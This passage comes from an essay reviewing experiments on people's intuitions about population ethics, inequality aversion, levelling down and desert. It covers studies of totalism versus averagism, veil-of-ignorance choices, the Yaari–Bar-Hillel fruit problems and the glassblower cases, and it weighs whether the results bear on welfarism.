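(For the unhappy civilisations, the levels are −90, −70 and −50, and the larger one has the worse total.)

People would accept a ten-point drop in everyone's happiness in exchange for a population a hundred times larger, but not a fifty-point drop. At a happiness level of 50, population size hardly mattered. Increasing the population from 100,000 to a billion makes total happiness 10,000 times larger, but the quick answers about happy people rose only from 2.71 to 2.91. Lowering the happiness level from 90 to 70 had changed those answers by 1.28 points.

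Caviola and colleagues suspect that people require a minimum average happiness, above 50, and that no number of extra people can make up for falling below it. If so, people would surely reject the repugnant conclusion, where the average is 1, although the experiments didn't include that comparison.

But people are also insensitive to large numbers. In a well-known study, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Participants could easily judge a happiness of 50 on a scale that ends at 100, but they may have understood a billion people only as "a lot". So a participant who chose the 1,000 people may never have weighed a billion fairly happy lives against them. Population size had a clearer effect when the people were unhappy, so participants weren't ignoring it altogether.

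Participants disagreed much more than the averages suggest. For 100,000 people at 70, the averages are close to 4, and the paper describes participants as roughly indifferent. But individual answers were about as spread out as if people had used all seven points of the scale equally often, so many must have had definite preferences in opposite directions. The Unjournal's second evaluator objects, with some justification, that an average of different moral views may not be a view anyone holds. A mean near the middle could come from people who each care about both the total and the average, or from some who care only about the total and others who care only about the average.

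Reflection moved answers towards the total, by roughly half a point for happy populations and a third of a point for unhappy ones. With 100,000 people at 90, the quick answers were already on the totalist side, and the reflective ones were further along it. This is evidence against the explanation that an instruction to distrust one's gut simply pushes people towards the middle of the scale. Reflective participants still weren't totalists overall, since their answers across the five comparisons averaged 3.9 for happy populations and 4.0 for unhappy ones.

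Time to think may matter because participants were given the average but had to work out the total. Caviola and colleagues accept that intuition might favour the total if that were the easier figure to see. People also tend to focus on proportions and neglect absolute numbers. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, for example, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900.

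People may instead treat a population as if it were one life. They would then judge a society only by the mix of happiness in it, regardless of how many people it contains. In a 2015 study, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom found that people judged the spread of happiness across a group much as they judged its spread across a lifetime. The nearly equal figures of 76% and 75% in Caviola and colleagues' first experiment also fit this explanation.

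Starmans and Bloom also found that the vast majority preferred one person at level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. If the levels can simply be added, the totals are 5 and 15, and this preference would favor the average over the total. However, level 1 meant "very sad", and if very sad lives have negative welfare, the fifteen people have a worse total as well as a worse average.

### Adding people to a miserable world

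The last experiment tested the implications of averagism that philosophers find most objectionable. Participants, who had already accepted that lives below 0 are not worth living, compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90. The second civilisation has a slightly better average, −95, but almost twice as much suffering. Participants still leaned towards it, scoring 3.30 when they answered quickly and 3.65 after reflection, on a scale where lower numbers favour the better average. They favoured the larger civilisation more strongly when the extra people were at −10, with scores of 2.27 and 2.46. Maximin can't account for this preference, because the worst-off people are at −100 in both civilisations.

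People opposed adding 1,000 people with a happiness level of +10 to a population of 1,000 at +100, but slightly favoured adding 1,000 at +90. Telling people to reflect made their answers about happy populations significantly more totalist. The shift was smaller for unhappy populations and could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that telling people to reflect makes them less likely to reach the more disturbing judgment.

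Caviola and colleagues infer that most people hold a mixture of the two views, since few chose either end of the scale. With the extra people at ±10, 40% chose the averagist end and 7% the totalist end. But choosing either end meant rating one civilisation *much* better. A strict averagist might consider a change from −100 to −95 only a small improvement and answer 3, so these figures may well understate how many people follow a single rule.

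Many of the same people rejected the principle behind their answers. When the researchers asked them directly whether it is good or bad for new people to come into existence with lives not worth living, if those lives are less unhappy than the current average, they said it was bad. Of those who read about unhappy populations, 35% gave a totalist answer to this question after giving averagist answers to the comparisons, and the two sets of answers were only weakly related.

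We would expect a reversal much like this if people construct their answers on the spot. "Is it bad to add miserable people?" draws attention to the new people, while a comparison of two civilisations draws attention to the general level of happiness. A participant might also have answered a different question, namely which civilisation she would rather be born into. Behind a veil of ignorance, it would be sensible to prefer an average of −95 to one of −100, however many others are suffering.

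To find out whether people have stable views about such trade-offs, researchers would have to give the same person many dilemmas. Before these experiments, David Althaus proposed this in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. In his example, a few hundred people would answer thirty dilemmas about happiness and suffering. If those who demanded the most happiness in the first fifteen also did so in the rest, they would probably have a real view about how happiness and suffering compare.

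There seem to be no direct replications of the nine experiments, and Reinstein's search for follow-up work found none. *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) comes closest to being a successor. It presents an experiment designed to estimate the public's preferences from the allocations each participant makes in three treatments. Reinstein recommends repeating the original studies around the world with different wordings, which would be worthwhile because all the original participants were American.

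### An ideal population of 100 unhappy people

None of these results can confirm welfarism, because the civilisations differed only in size and happiness, so even a pluralist could compare them only on those two features. Caviola and colleagues deliberately limited their questions to happiness and suffering, and think that many people also value things such as knowledge and beauty.

The checks also removed some people who might have disagreed with the set-up. In the last experiment, 67 people would not accept that lives below 0 on the happiness scale are not worth living. They may have been thinking of someone like Van Gogh, who perhaps suffered more than he enjoyed life but achieved extraordinary things. Such cases are a reason to doubt hedonism, but a welfarist can share that doubt.

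One result might suggest that people value something besides welfare. After choosing between large and small civilisations, participants gave the ideal size for the kind they had read about. The median was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one. A totalist would want no unhappy people, and an averagist has no reason to prefer 100 to any other number. Caviola and colleagues say they don't know why people didn't answer zero, but suggest that some may want humanity to continue for its own sake.

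Participants may have preferred a small unhappy population to none, but the wording of the question may also explain their answers. It asked for the ideal size of a *civilisation*, which implies that there are some people in it. A median of 100 also means that at least half the answers were 100 or lower, and some of those may have been zero. In the first experiment, where nonexistence was an explicit alternative, the average participant thought that about three quarters of a world's people had to be happy for it to be better than no world. It would be odd if the same public wanted a world in which nobody is happy. Offering participants a direct choice between 100 unhappy people and nobody would help to settle this.

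Even a clear preference for the 100 people over none would not refute welfarism. A rule that gives a bonus to any society with members still depends only on the list of members' welfare levels, because a list with a hundred entries differs from an empty one. To test whether people value humanity's survival apart from anyone's welfare, an experimenter could ask them to choose between a hundred unhappy humans and a hundred equally unhappy members of another intelligent species.

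## Equal and unequal distributions of welfare

In most of the comparisons between large and small populations, everyone within a civilisation was equally happy. In real societies some people are much better off than others, and people may care how welfare is spread as well as how much of it there is.

Many people say they dislike large differences in income, but that doesn't show that they care how welfare is distributed. An extra £1,000 usually raises a cleaner's welfare more than a banker's. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. Incomes of £100,000 and £4,000 then give welfare levels of 10 and 2, a total of 12. If the two people share the money equally, each has a welfare of about 7.2, for a total of 14.4. So someone who wants only the largest total will choose equal incomes. *Egalitarianism and altruism in health* calls this an unintended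 egalitarian outcome, and adds that concern for others whose welfare is low can have a similar effect.

An experimenter who wants to know whether people value equality itself therefore has to ask about distributions of welfare, not money.

### Discounting welfare as if it were money

In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) tested whether people distinguish money or years of life from the utility they provide. In two studies, participants judged the desirability of various distributions of money or life expectancy. As one would expect, they were less sensitive to changes at the top of each scale. They also rated the utility of each outcome for the person receiving it, then judged distributions of these ratings instead of dollars or years.

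The ratings already reflected that an extra dollar does less for a rich person, so participants had no need to adjust for this again. But they discounted high ratings in the same way. In the example above, this is like taking the square root of welfare as well as the square root of income. Welfare levels of 10 and 2 then score about 4.6, while 5.5 and 5.5 score about 4.7, so a person who judges this way prefers the equal pair even though its total welfare is lower.

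Greene and Baron think people take a rule of thumb that is sensible for money and wrongly apply it to utility, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarianism. In one experiment, participants were also averse to risk when gambling with utility. This fits Greene and Baron's explanation, because a gamble that affects only one person raises no question of fairness.

However, anyone who ranks societies by a priority-weighted sum will also discount high levels of welfare, but deliberately, so we can't tell from the pattern of answers whether people have made a mistake or hold this view. Participants also may not have treated the rating scale as having equal steps. If going from 90 to 100 seemed a smaller improvement than going from 10 to 20, even someone who simply adds up welfare should discount the top of the scale.

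### Life situations instead of numbers

In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) gave people something more concrete to judge. They recruited 300 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and lost three participants when their connections dropped.

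The 297 who remained read five short descriptions of a person's career, relationships and physical fitness. They rated how satisfied each person would be with his or her own life, from 0 to 10, setting aside their own preferences. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The people in the two worst situations had increasing trouble with their mental health, and the person in the worst situation was also seriously ill. The main results exclude the participants, about 5%, who rated some situations out of order. In the pilot, a few people had defended such ratings by saying that they needed challenges rather than a perfect life.

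Participants then made two kinds of choice. In the personal choices, they made a medical decision between a guaranteed life situation and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. In the societal choices, they imagined being a policymaker and chose between a policy that gave everybody the same life satisfaction and one that benefited some people and disadvantaged the rest. They were told that the policy would affect them too, but not which group they would be in.

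Suppose the equal policy puts everyone at 6, and the unequal one puts some people at 8 and others at 4. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2, so the average was 6 under both policies. Each time a participant refused the unequal policy, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

### The aversion score

Let $U_w$, $U_b$ and $U_l$ be the value that a participant places on the better outcome, the guaranteed one and the worse one. If she is indifferent between the policies when the chance of the worse outcome is $p$, then

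$$U_b = pU_l + (1-p)U_w$$

Subtracting $U_l$ from both sides gives $U_b - U_l = (1-p)(U_w - U_l)$, which is how much the fall matters to her. Subtracting both sides from $U_w$ gives $U_w - U_b = p(U_w - U_l)$, which is how much the rise matters. The aversion score, λ, is the first divided by the second:

$$\lambda = \frac{U_b - U_l}{U_w - U_b} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A score of 1 means that the fall and the rise matter equally, and a higher score means that the fall matters more.

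Participants did not have to state an exact $p$, so Cooper and colleagues used the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the lowest chance a participant refused and the highest she accepted. For someone who refuses 1 in 5 and accepts 1 in 10, this is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.1}$, or about 0.141, and her score is 0.859/0.141, or about 6.1. In the example, she refuses an average of 7.2 to keep everyone at 6, and accepts only when the average reaches 7.6.

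This measure is coarse. Her true score could be anywhere from 4 to 9, and the next possible scores down and up are 2.2 and 30.6. A person who accepts the even split scores 0.4, while one who refuses it and then accepts 1 in 5 scores 2.2. So someone who hardly cares about inequality may count as averse because she had to choose one option or the other unless she pressed "can't choose".

### Caution for oneself and for society

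These were the median scores, with the usual rating of each situation in place of its description:

| Guaranteed level | Possible outcomes of the alternative | Personal choice | Societal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 or 6 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8 or 4 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6 or 2 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4 or death | 2.2 | 30.6 |

Some participants wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million chance of death on society's behalf. When choices involving death were excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to societal inequality. The two aversions had a correlation of 0.62, so people who took more risks for themselves also tended to take more for others. Cooper and colleagues describe 73% as more averse to societal inequality than to personal risk, but this figure seems to include people whose two scores were equal.

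Aversion to inequality had no detectable link with politics. Its correlation with a left–right scale, built from five questions about economic and social attitudes, was −0.05, and the study could have detected a correlation of about 0.12. If anything, people on the right were slightly more averse. Voters for the three largest parties also didn't differ significantly in their aversion.

This is surprising, since people on the left usually support redistribution more strongly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction may not trigger people's usual reactions to arguments about money. The questions also left out how satisfaction is currently distributed in Britain, so participants couldn't use their opinion of the status quo as a shortcut. Left and right may disagree mainly about which policies work and why some people do badly, and less about which outcomes are better.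 That seems plausible, but a single British study with a five-question political scale is weak evidence for it.

### How much satisfaction people would give up

The researchers also used these choices to estimate what equal level of life satisfaction would be as good as the UK's actual unequal distribution, which averaged 7.45 out of 10. The median participant's societal choices implied a level of 5.69, a loss of almost 1.8 points. Averaging participants' valuations, which accounts for the strength of each person's preferences, gave 6.53, a loss of 0.9. The personal choices implied losses of 0.65 and 0.46 respectively.

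The figure of 1.8 is an upper estimate, and a shaky one. No participant chose between the UK's distribution and an equal one, so the researchers inferred the answer by linking several choices together. Small differences multiply with each link. Someone who scores 6.1 every time values the step from 4 to 6 about six times as much as the step from 6 to 8, and the step from 2 to 4 about 227 times as much as the step from 8 to 10. The few people at the bottom then almost determine the result. According to Cooper and colleagues, the median participant would see little difference between losing 1.8 points and losing 0.9.

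People also tend to treat small chances as bigger than they are. If participants did this as much as the median person in an earlier experiment, a 14% chance would have felt like about 26%, and a score of 6.1 would really be about 2.4. With this correction, the four estimated losses fall to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. With the weights of that experiment's most extreme participant, none exceeds 0.36. Nobody has measured how people weigh chances below 1 in 100, so these corrections are guesses too. Still, they make a loss well under a point look more credible than one of 1.8.

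### Simple summing and welfarism

A person who accepts lower average life satisfaction to keep everyone equal may still be judging societies by total welfare. Each extra point of life satisfaction could add less welfare than the last, as extra money does. If falling from 6 to 4 harms a person more than rising from 6 to 8 benefits them, someone who just adds up *welfare* would also prefer everyone at 6 to an even split between 4 and 8. The worst two situations involved illness as well as dissatisfaction, which makes this explanation more likely.

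If a participant wants to maximize her own expected welfare, her score on the personal choices measures how much worse she thinks the fall is than the rise. If she also ranks societies by adding up welfare, she should use the same weights for everyone, and her two scores should match. The typical scores were 2.2 and 6.1. A tendency to exaggerate small chances doesn't easily explain the gap, because both kinds of choice used the same odds.

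Something other than a dislike of inequality might explain this finding. Cooper and colleagues mention that people may be more careful with other people's lives, unsure what others would want, or anxious to look responsible in the role of policymaker. The policy's description may also matter. The policymaker "disadvantages" some people, so participants may have objected to causing harm rather than to the unequal result. A version in which both distributions arose by accident would help to separate these two objections.

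If we take the answers at face value, they are inconsistent with ranking societies of the same size by total or average welfare, but consistent with welfarism. A rule could give 0 points to each person at level 4, 6.1 to each person at 6 and 7.1 to each person at 8, and rank societies by their average points. A society with everyone at 6 averages 6.1 points. One with a fifth of its people at 4 and the rest at 8 averages 5.7, so it ranks lower, and one with only a tenth at 4 averages 6.4, so it ranks higher. The participant who scored 6.1 made exactly these choices. The rule is a priority-weighted sum divided by the number of people, and it uses only people's levels.

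Like the population experiments, this one gave people only welfare to compare, so it can't tell us whether they are also pluralists.

### Income floors and runaway trolleys

Earlier experiments with a veil of ignorance seem at first to have conflicting results. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income each of them would get. They could maximise the lowest income, which is close to what John Rawls proposed, or maximise the average, as John Harsanyi proposed. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between richest and poorest. The choice affected their real pay, and a group that couldn't agree got a randomly chosen distribution.

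One practice problem shows how the principles differ. Maximising the average income selects a distribution that ranged from $12,000 to $32,000 and averaged $21,600, assuming its five income classes were equally large. Maximising the lowest income selects one that ranged from $15,000 to $21,000 and averaged $18,200. A guaranteed minimum of $14,000 selects a third, which ranged from $14,000 to $31,000 and averaged $21,200. Compared with the first distribution, the third raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400.

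Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose a high average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose to maximise the average, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. In discussion, many students wanted to protect the poor and keep a reward for hard work. One hoped to be rich, but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". Another argued that there would be more crime without a minimum, which is a concern about everyone's welfare rather than about equality.

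These results count heavily against Rawls's prediction. They are weaker evidence on whether people simply sum welfare, because the groups were distributing income, not welfare. A student who cared only about total welfare could want a minimum income because an extra few thousand dollars matters most to the poorest. She might also just be insuring herself, as people insure their houses against fire, a comparison Frohlich and Oppenheimer take from R. M. Hare.

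Participants in the British study seem to have cared about losses even among people who were doing reasonably well. When the guaranteed level was 8 and nobody would drop below 6, the median societal score was still 6.1, although people with a life satisfaction of 6 are far from destitute. The study therefore doesn't support the view that people want a minimum for everyone and don't mind inequality above it. The students may have accepted inequality above the minimum because they thought that high incomes encourage work, an effect that was irrelevant to the British policymakers' choices.

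Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the veil of ignorance in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge will stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. They then judged the ordinary version, and approved of pushing more often than people who hadn't done the exercise. The researchers found similar effects with a medical dilemma, real donations to more and less effective charities, and driverless cars. In one experiment about cars, a comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the single passenger instead of one of the nine pedestrians. The equal-chance group gave more utilitarian answers than this group, so practice with probabilities doesn't explain the effect.

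Huang and colleagues call these choices utilitarian, but the footbridge case doesn't test whether the veil turns people against equality, because equality isn't at stake. One outcome leaves five people alive and one dead, and the other leaves one alive and five dead. If the people in each outcome are ranked from worst off to best off, the first outcome is at least as good at every rank. Saving the five is better by the total, the average and the priority-weighted sum, while the two outcomes are equal under maximin. People hold back because they object to killing someone, so the veil may weaken that objection without making anyone less averse to inequality.

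### Making everyone worse off

When the British participants chose to have everyone at 6, they accepted a lower average for the sake of equality, but the people who would otherwise have been at 4 gained. Levelling down, by contrast, makes the better-off worse off and benefits nobody. Derek Parfit thought this possibility was a reason to give priority to the worst off instead of valuing equality for its own sake. *The ideal of equal health revisited* gives the standard example: nobody would argue that we should "blind the sighted" to make them equal to the blind.

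When the choice is less gruesome, many people do prefer to level down. In *Is more health always better?*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009) discuss a survey they carried out in Spain in 1999. Respondents read that a high social class had a life expectancy of 75 years and a low one 70. One health programme would add two years for both classes. Another, at the same cost, would add four years for the low class and nothing for the high class. If respondents preferred the second programme, the interviewer reduced its benefit in six-month steps, down to two years. At that point, the high and low classes would live to 77 and 72 under the first programme, and to 75 and 72 under the second. Of the 973 people who gave valid answers, 57% still chose the second programme.

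But respondents couldn't say that the two programmes were equally good. Anyone who cared only about the worse-off class would have had no reason to prefer either, since that class reached 72 under both. People may also have kept choosing the same programme because its benefits shrank gradually. Abásolo and Tsuchiya therefore designed a new questionnaire that let people call the programmes equally good at the start, put the later choices in random order for some respondents, and added a programme that was worse for *both* classes. They report that the new results confirmed the old ones. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, say that more than half of respondents in both Spanish surveys would lower the health of both groups, but the first survey did not offer that choice.

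Cookson and colleagues suspected that people answer this way because they see only the inequality and overlook the lost years. They invited 60 members of the public in York to a discussion event. Participants read that the richest fifth of people in England live 74 years in full health, on average, and the poorest fifth 62. They then made a series of choices between two programmes. The first added seven years for the rich and three for the poor. The second added three years for the rich, and its benefit for the poor fell from eight years to two over the series. In the final choice, the rich would have 81 healthy years and the poor 65 under the first programme, compared with 77 and 64 under the second, so both groups would have fewer healthy years under the second.

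Among the 29 people who used a paper questionnaire, 76% gave what the researchers call strict egalitarian answers, meaning that they either cared only about the health of the poor or were willing to level down. At least half of the 29 were willing to level down. After all 29 watched an animated debate between characters with different views, only 21% gave strict egalitarian answers. Another 30 people used an interactive version that showed how each choice affected total health and inequality, and only 23% of them gave such answers even before watching the debate.

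Neither method was neutral. In the debate, the character who favoured levelling down was called a socialist, while the one who favoured a compromise was called pragmatic and had the last word. In the interactive version, about a quarter of people initially favoured the rich, perhaps because the slider started at that end of the scale. Still, a short debate eliminated most of the strict answers, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to level down and fits the idea that people form some of these answers on the spot.

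Participants remained averse to inequality, but more moderately. After the video, the typical participant in the paper group still valued a small health gain for the poorest fifth about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. In the interactive group, the typical participant valued it 2.6 times as much. These results are better evidence of a stable preference than the original 76%, although the groups were too small for the exact numbers to mean much.

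The scenarios also made levelling down unusually easy to accept. Nobody in them lost years they already had, and Cookson and colleagues point out that failing to help people may seem less objectionable than harming them. The healthier group was also richer, so some respondents may have felt that a public programme should not widen its advantage.

Even a firm preference for levelling down would be compatible with welfarism. Someone might score a society by its average welfare minus the gap between its best-off and worst-off members. Two people at 9 and 5 would score 7 − 4 = 3, while two people both at 4 would score 4 − 0 = 4. This rule ranks the second pair higher even though both people are worse off, yet it depends only on their welfare. It violates the Pareto principle, so Kaplow and Shavell's objection to pluralists also applies to a welfarist who dislikes inequality enough.

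No experiment seems to have put this choice to people in terms of happiness or life satisfaction. The British study could easily have done so by offering one policy that puts everyone at 6 and another that puts half the population at 7 and half at 9.

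## Need, taste and desert when welfare is the same

The studies of inequality told participants little except how well off people would be. To test whether participants care about anything else, an experimenter can offer the same welfare levels twice and change only where the welfare comes from. The economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel did this with a shipment of fruit.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

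Most respondents in *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) were applicants to the Hebrew University whose entrance exam ended with an extra problem. They had five minutes to choose the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith.

In one version, the fruit meets a bodily need. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and the more the better. Jones has no use for avocados, so suppose Smith gets all of them and Jones gets $g$ of the grapefruit. Their intakes are then:

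- Jones: $100g$
- Smith: $50(12-g) + 50 \times 12 = 1200 - 50g$

The total intake is $1200 + 50g$, where $g$ is the number of grapefruit Jones gets, so it is highest when he gets all twelve. The intakes are equal when he gets eight, and maximin also selects that division.

In another version, the men want the fruit for its taste. Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so a dollar should mean much the same to each. If we measure enjoyment by how many cents each man would pay, the formulas are the same as before.

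| Division | Jones's welfare | Smith's welfare | Need (163 people) | Taste (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit to Jones, the rest to Smith | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit to Jones, the rest to Smith | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit to Jones, the rest to Smith | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones, the rest to Smith | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% |

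The pairs of numbers in the middle columns are the same in both versions, so a welfarist should answer the same way whether the numbers describe a metabolism or a liking for grapefruit. Each participant saw only one version, so we can't tell whether any individual would have answered the other differently. But if all the participants had been welfarists, the two groups should have given roughly the same mixture of answers, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

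The contrast grew when Yaari and Bar-Hillel reduced Smith's benefit from each piece of fruit from 50 units to 20. Equalising now meant giving him eight of the grapefruit, so that both men got 400 units. When the fruit met a need, 82% again chose to equalise, but when it satisfied a taste, only 6% did, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) describes the same pattern in a later set of cases. People give a larger share to whoever gets less nourishment from the food, but also to whoever gets more pleasure from it.

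People don't always put need first, though. In a third need version, Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Compared with giving Jones six grapefruit, equalising the amounts their bodies extracted would raise Smith from about 164 milligrams to 200 and lower Jones from 600 to 200. Only 38% of 52 people chose to equalise.

### Whether the welfare really was the same

Milligrams and cents aren't units of welfare, so a welfarist can deny that the two versions match. Baron (1993), in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, objected that the vitamin problem leaves out information a utilitarian needs. If each man must have 800 milligrams to stay alive, a utilitarian would also give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith four. If each extra milligram does less good than the last, the best division gives Jones between eight and twelve.

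However, the benefits would have to fall off very steeply. If welfare rose with the square root of vitamin intake, or even with its logarithm, giving Jones all twelve would still produce the highest total of the five divisions. A survival threshold would explain the 82%, but no single threshold fits both versions. If the threshold is 800, the people who put both men at 400 let both die when they could have saved Jones. If it is 400, every division in the table keeps both men alive, and there is no reason to insist on eight. Different people answered the two questions, so each group could have imagined its own threshold, but many people would have had to guess the same threshold that happened to fit their answer.

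A better reply is that needs affect welfare more than tastes do. A vitamin shortage can ruin a life, but liking avocados only mildly rarely makes a life go badly. A welfarist who gives priority to the worse off might therefore equalise the vitamins people get, but maximise total pleasure when only small pleasures are at stake.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel had one more problem that bears on this, in which both men have bodily needs. Grapefruit contain only vitamin F, which Jones needs, and avocados only vitamin G, which Smith needs. But Jones also requires half a milligram of G to use each milligram of F. The possible pairs of benefits are exactly those of the first problem, from 800 each to 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. This time only 37% of 110 people equalised, and 38% chose the highest total, compared with 82% and 2% before. (The researchers left out the 900–750 division by mistake, but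 few people had wanted it the first time.)

So the greater importance of needs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people were thinking about the fruit itself. Only the avocados are in dispute in this problem, and sharing them equally gives the highest total. But nobody in the original problem chose to share only the disputed grapefruit equally. A welfarist could also reply that 800 milligrams of one vitamin may not do as much good as 800 of another.

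I'm not very worried about participants' arithmetic, since the lists showed how many milligrams each man would get. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention no comparable figures for the taste version, so only the people who read about vitamins may have seen two matching numbers. Someone sitting an exam might assume that matching numbers indicate the right answer.

A version about beliefs makes this more plausible. Jones *believes* that only grapefruit contain the vitamin, Smith believes that both fruits do, and nobody knows who is right. Either way, any given fruit would benefit both men equally. Yet 51% chose the division in which each man thinks he is getting 800 milligrams, and 34% split everything in half. A group of economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think, answered similarly. People are clearly drawn to matching numbers, although no majority chose them when the men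 had different vitamin needs.

The fruit problems are still strong evidence against the idea that people apply one welfarist rule to whatever numbers an experimenter calls utility. They are weaker evidence against welfarism itself, because participants never had to agree that the two men's lives would go equally well in both versions. *Mr. Fairmind is Post-Welfarist*, Schokkaert's 1998 survey of this research, interprets the results as a rejection of welfarism. It also says that later questionnaires by the economist Wulf Gaertner are almost impossible to reconcile with utilitarian ethics, but a welfarist needn't be a utilitarian.

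### Effort, talent and luck

People may treat needs and tastes differently because they hold others responsible for their tastes but not for their needs. Jones and Smith didn't choose their metabolisms, but few of us think society should compensate someone for not liking fruit much. The economist James Konow, who based his theory on questionnaires given to students and other adults, called a general version of this idea the accountability principle. As Schokkaert reports it, people's fair shares are proportional to what they contribute through things they control, and don't depend on differences they can't control.

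In a 1989 experiment, Schokkaert and Bert Overlaet asked Belgian students about two glassblowers, John and Peter, who run a business together and are both indispensable. John earns 500,000 francs a year and Peter 400,000. At the end of the year they have a profit of 90,000 francs to divide. Some students read that John earns more because he works five days a week and Peter four. Others read that John is more gifted and could earn more elsewhere.

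When John earned more because of effort, 82.5% of the students divided the profit in proportion to earnings, giving him 50,000, and 15% divided it equally. When he earned more because of talent, 37% chose the proportional division and 51% the equal one. The incomes and the profit were the same in both cases, so the students' choices depended on why John earned more.

The pattern changed when the business made a loss of 90,000. Only 41% of students wanted the harder-working John to bear a proportional share, and most wanted him to lose no more than Peter. Schokkaert suggests that people think the men have a claim to income they have already received. Another possible explanation is that students favoured the harder worker in both cases, since a proportional rule gives him more of a profit but also more of a loss.

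Experimenters can study luck through lotteries as well as through differences in talent. Alexander Cappelen, Bertil Tungodden and other economists have asked outside observers with no money at stake to decide the pay of two workers who have already finished a task. The observers tend to even out the pay when a lottery gave one worker the whole bonus, and to leave more of the inequality when that worker earned it by being more productive.

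A welfarist can accept some of this. If John works an extra day, he gives up a day of leisure, so he may need more money to be as well off as Peter. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *The poverty of psychology* (2017), Chris Bertram makes a similar point about the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought equality might require paying somebody $50 more for an arduous job. Paying people more for greater effort can therefore make their lives more equal. This argument is weaker when the bonus depends on productivity, because a more productive worker may not have worked longer or found the task harder.

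### Unfairness or inequality

In 2017, the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people are bothered by economic unfairness, which often comes with inequality, rather than by inequality itself (abstract quoted by Mankiw, 2017, in *Why people prefer unequal societies*). They point out that people asked to describe the ideal distribution of wealth in their country choose an unequal one. They also draw on laboratory studies, cross-cultural research, and experiments with babies and young children, and conclude that people prefer "fair inequality over unfair equality" (quoted in *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality*, Washington Examiner).

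Many laboratory studies seem to show that people want equality for its own sake, according to a passage reprinted in the TJ Ryan Foundation's *The science of inequality*. But when an experimenter asks someone to divide money between two strangers who have done nothing to earn more or less of it, an equal division is also the fair one, so these studies can't show whether people want equality or fairness.

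The same doubt applies to the British study of life satisfaction. If a policy puts some people at 8 and others at 4 for reasons unrelated to anything they did, a participant who rejects it may be objecting to the arbitrariness, and might accept the same spread if the people at 8 had earned it. So at least some of what looks like inequality aversion may be a concern about desert, which would count against welfarism.

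This evidence doesn't establish that people are indifferent to inequality in itself. Bloom, writing in Evonomics, says that there isn't "a smidgen of evidence" that humans naturally value equality for its own sake. But someone who dislikes inequality can also think that people should keep what they earn, and so accept some inequality while still wanting less of it. Choosing an unequal distribution of wealth as ideal isn't much evidence of a belief in desert either. Someone might choose one because people of sixty have had longer to save than people of twenty, or because she thinks, as many people do, that a society with no rewards for work would be poor.

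### Desert without incentives

The main welfarist explanation of desert is that paying people for working hard makes them work harder, which benefits everyone. Baron argues that rules such as "to each according to her contribution" are rough guides to the distribution that does the most good, and that people keep applying them even where they do no good. Schokkaert concedes that most research can't separate ideas of justice from concerns about incentives. Even the glassblowers might work longer next year if this year's profit goes to the one who worked more.

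One way to test this is to tell people that redistribution won't change anyone's behaviour. Schokkaert and Kurt Devooght did this when they asked 206 Belgian students to redistribute income among four women in similar jobs. Barbara is clever and hard-working and earns 350, Ann is less clever but hard-working and earns 300, Babette is clever but lazy and earns 200, and Anna is neither clever nor hard-working and earns 150.

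With incentives set aside, someone who only wants the most total welfare should favour nearly equal incomes, because money does more for people who have less of it. Hardly anyone chose full equality, which would have given each of the four women 250. Only 1% chose this or any other division that gave equally hard-working women the same income without preserving the whole reward for effort. But only 15% chose the division that best fits the accountability principle, with 325 for each hard worker and 175 for each of the others. About three quarters chose a division that neither gave equally hard-working women the same income nor preserved the whole reward for effort. Schokkaert suspects that some were thinking of ordinary income tax, which takes no account of effort or talent. Students may also have ignored the sentence about behaviour, or thought that the hard workers deserved something for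 their lost leisure.

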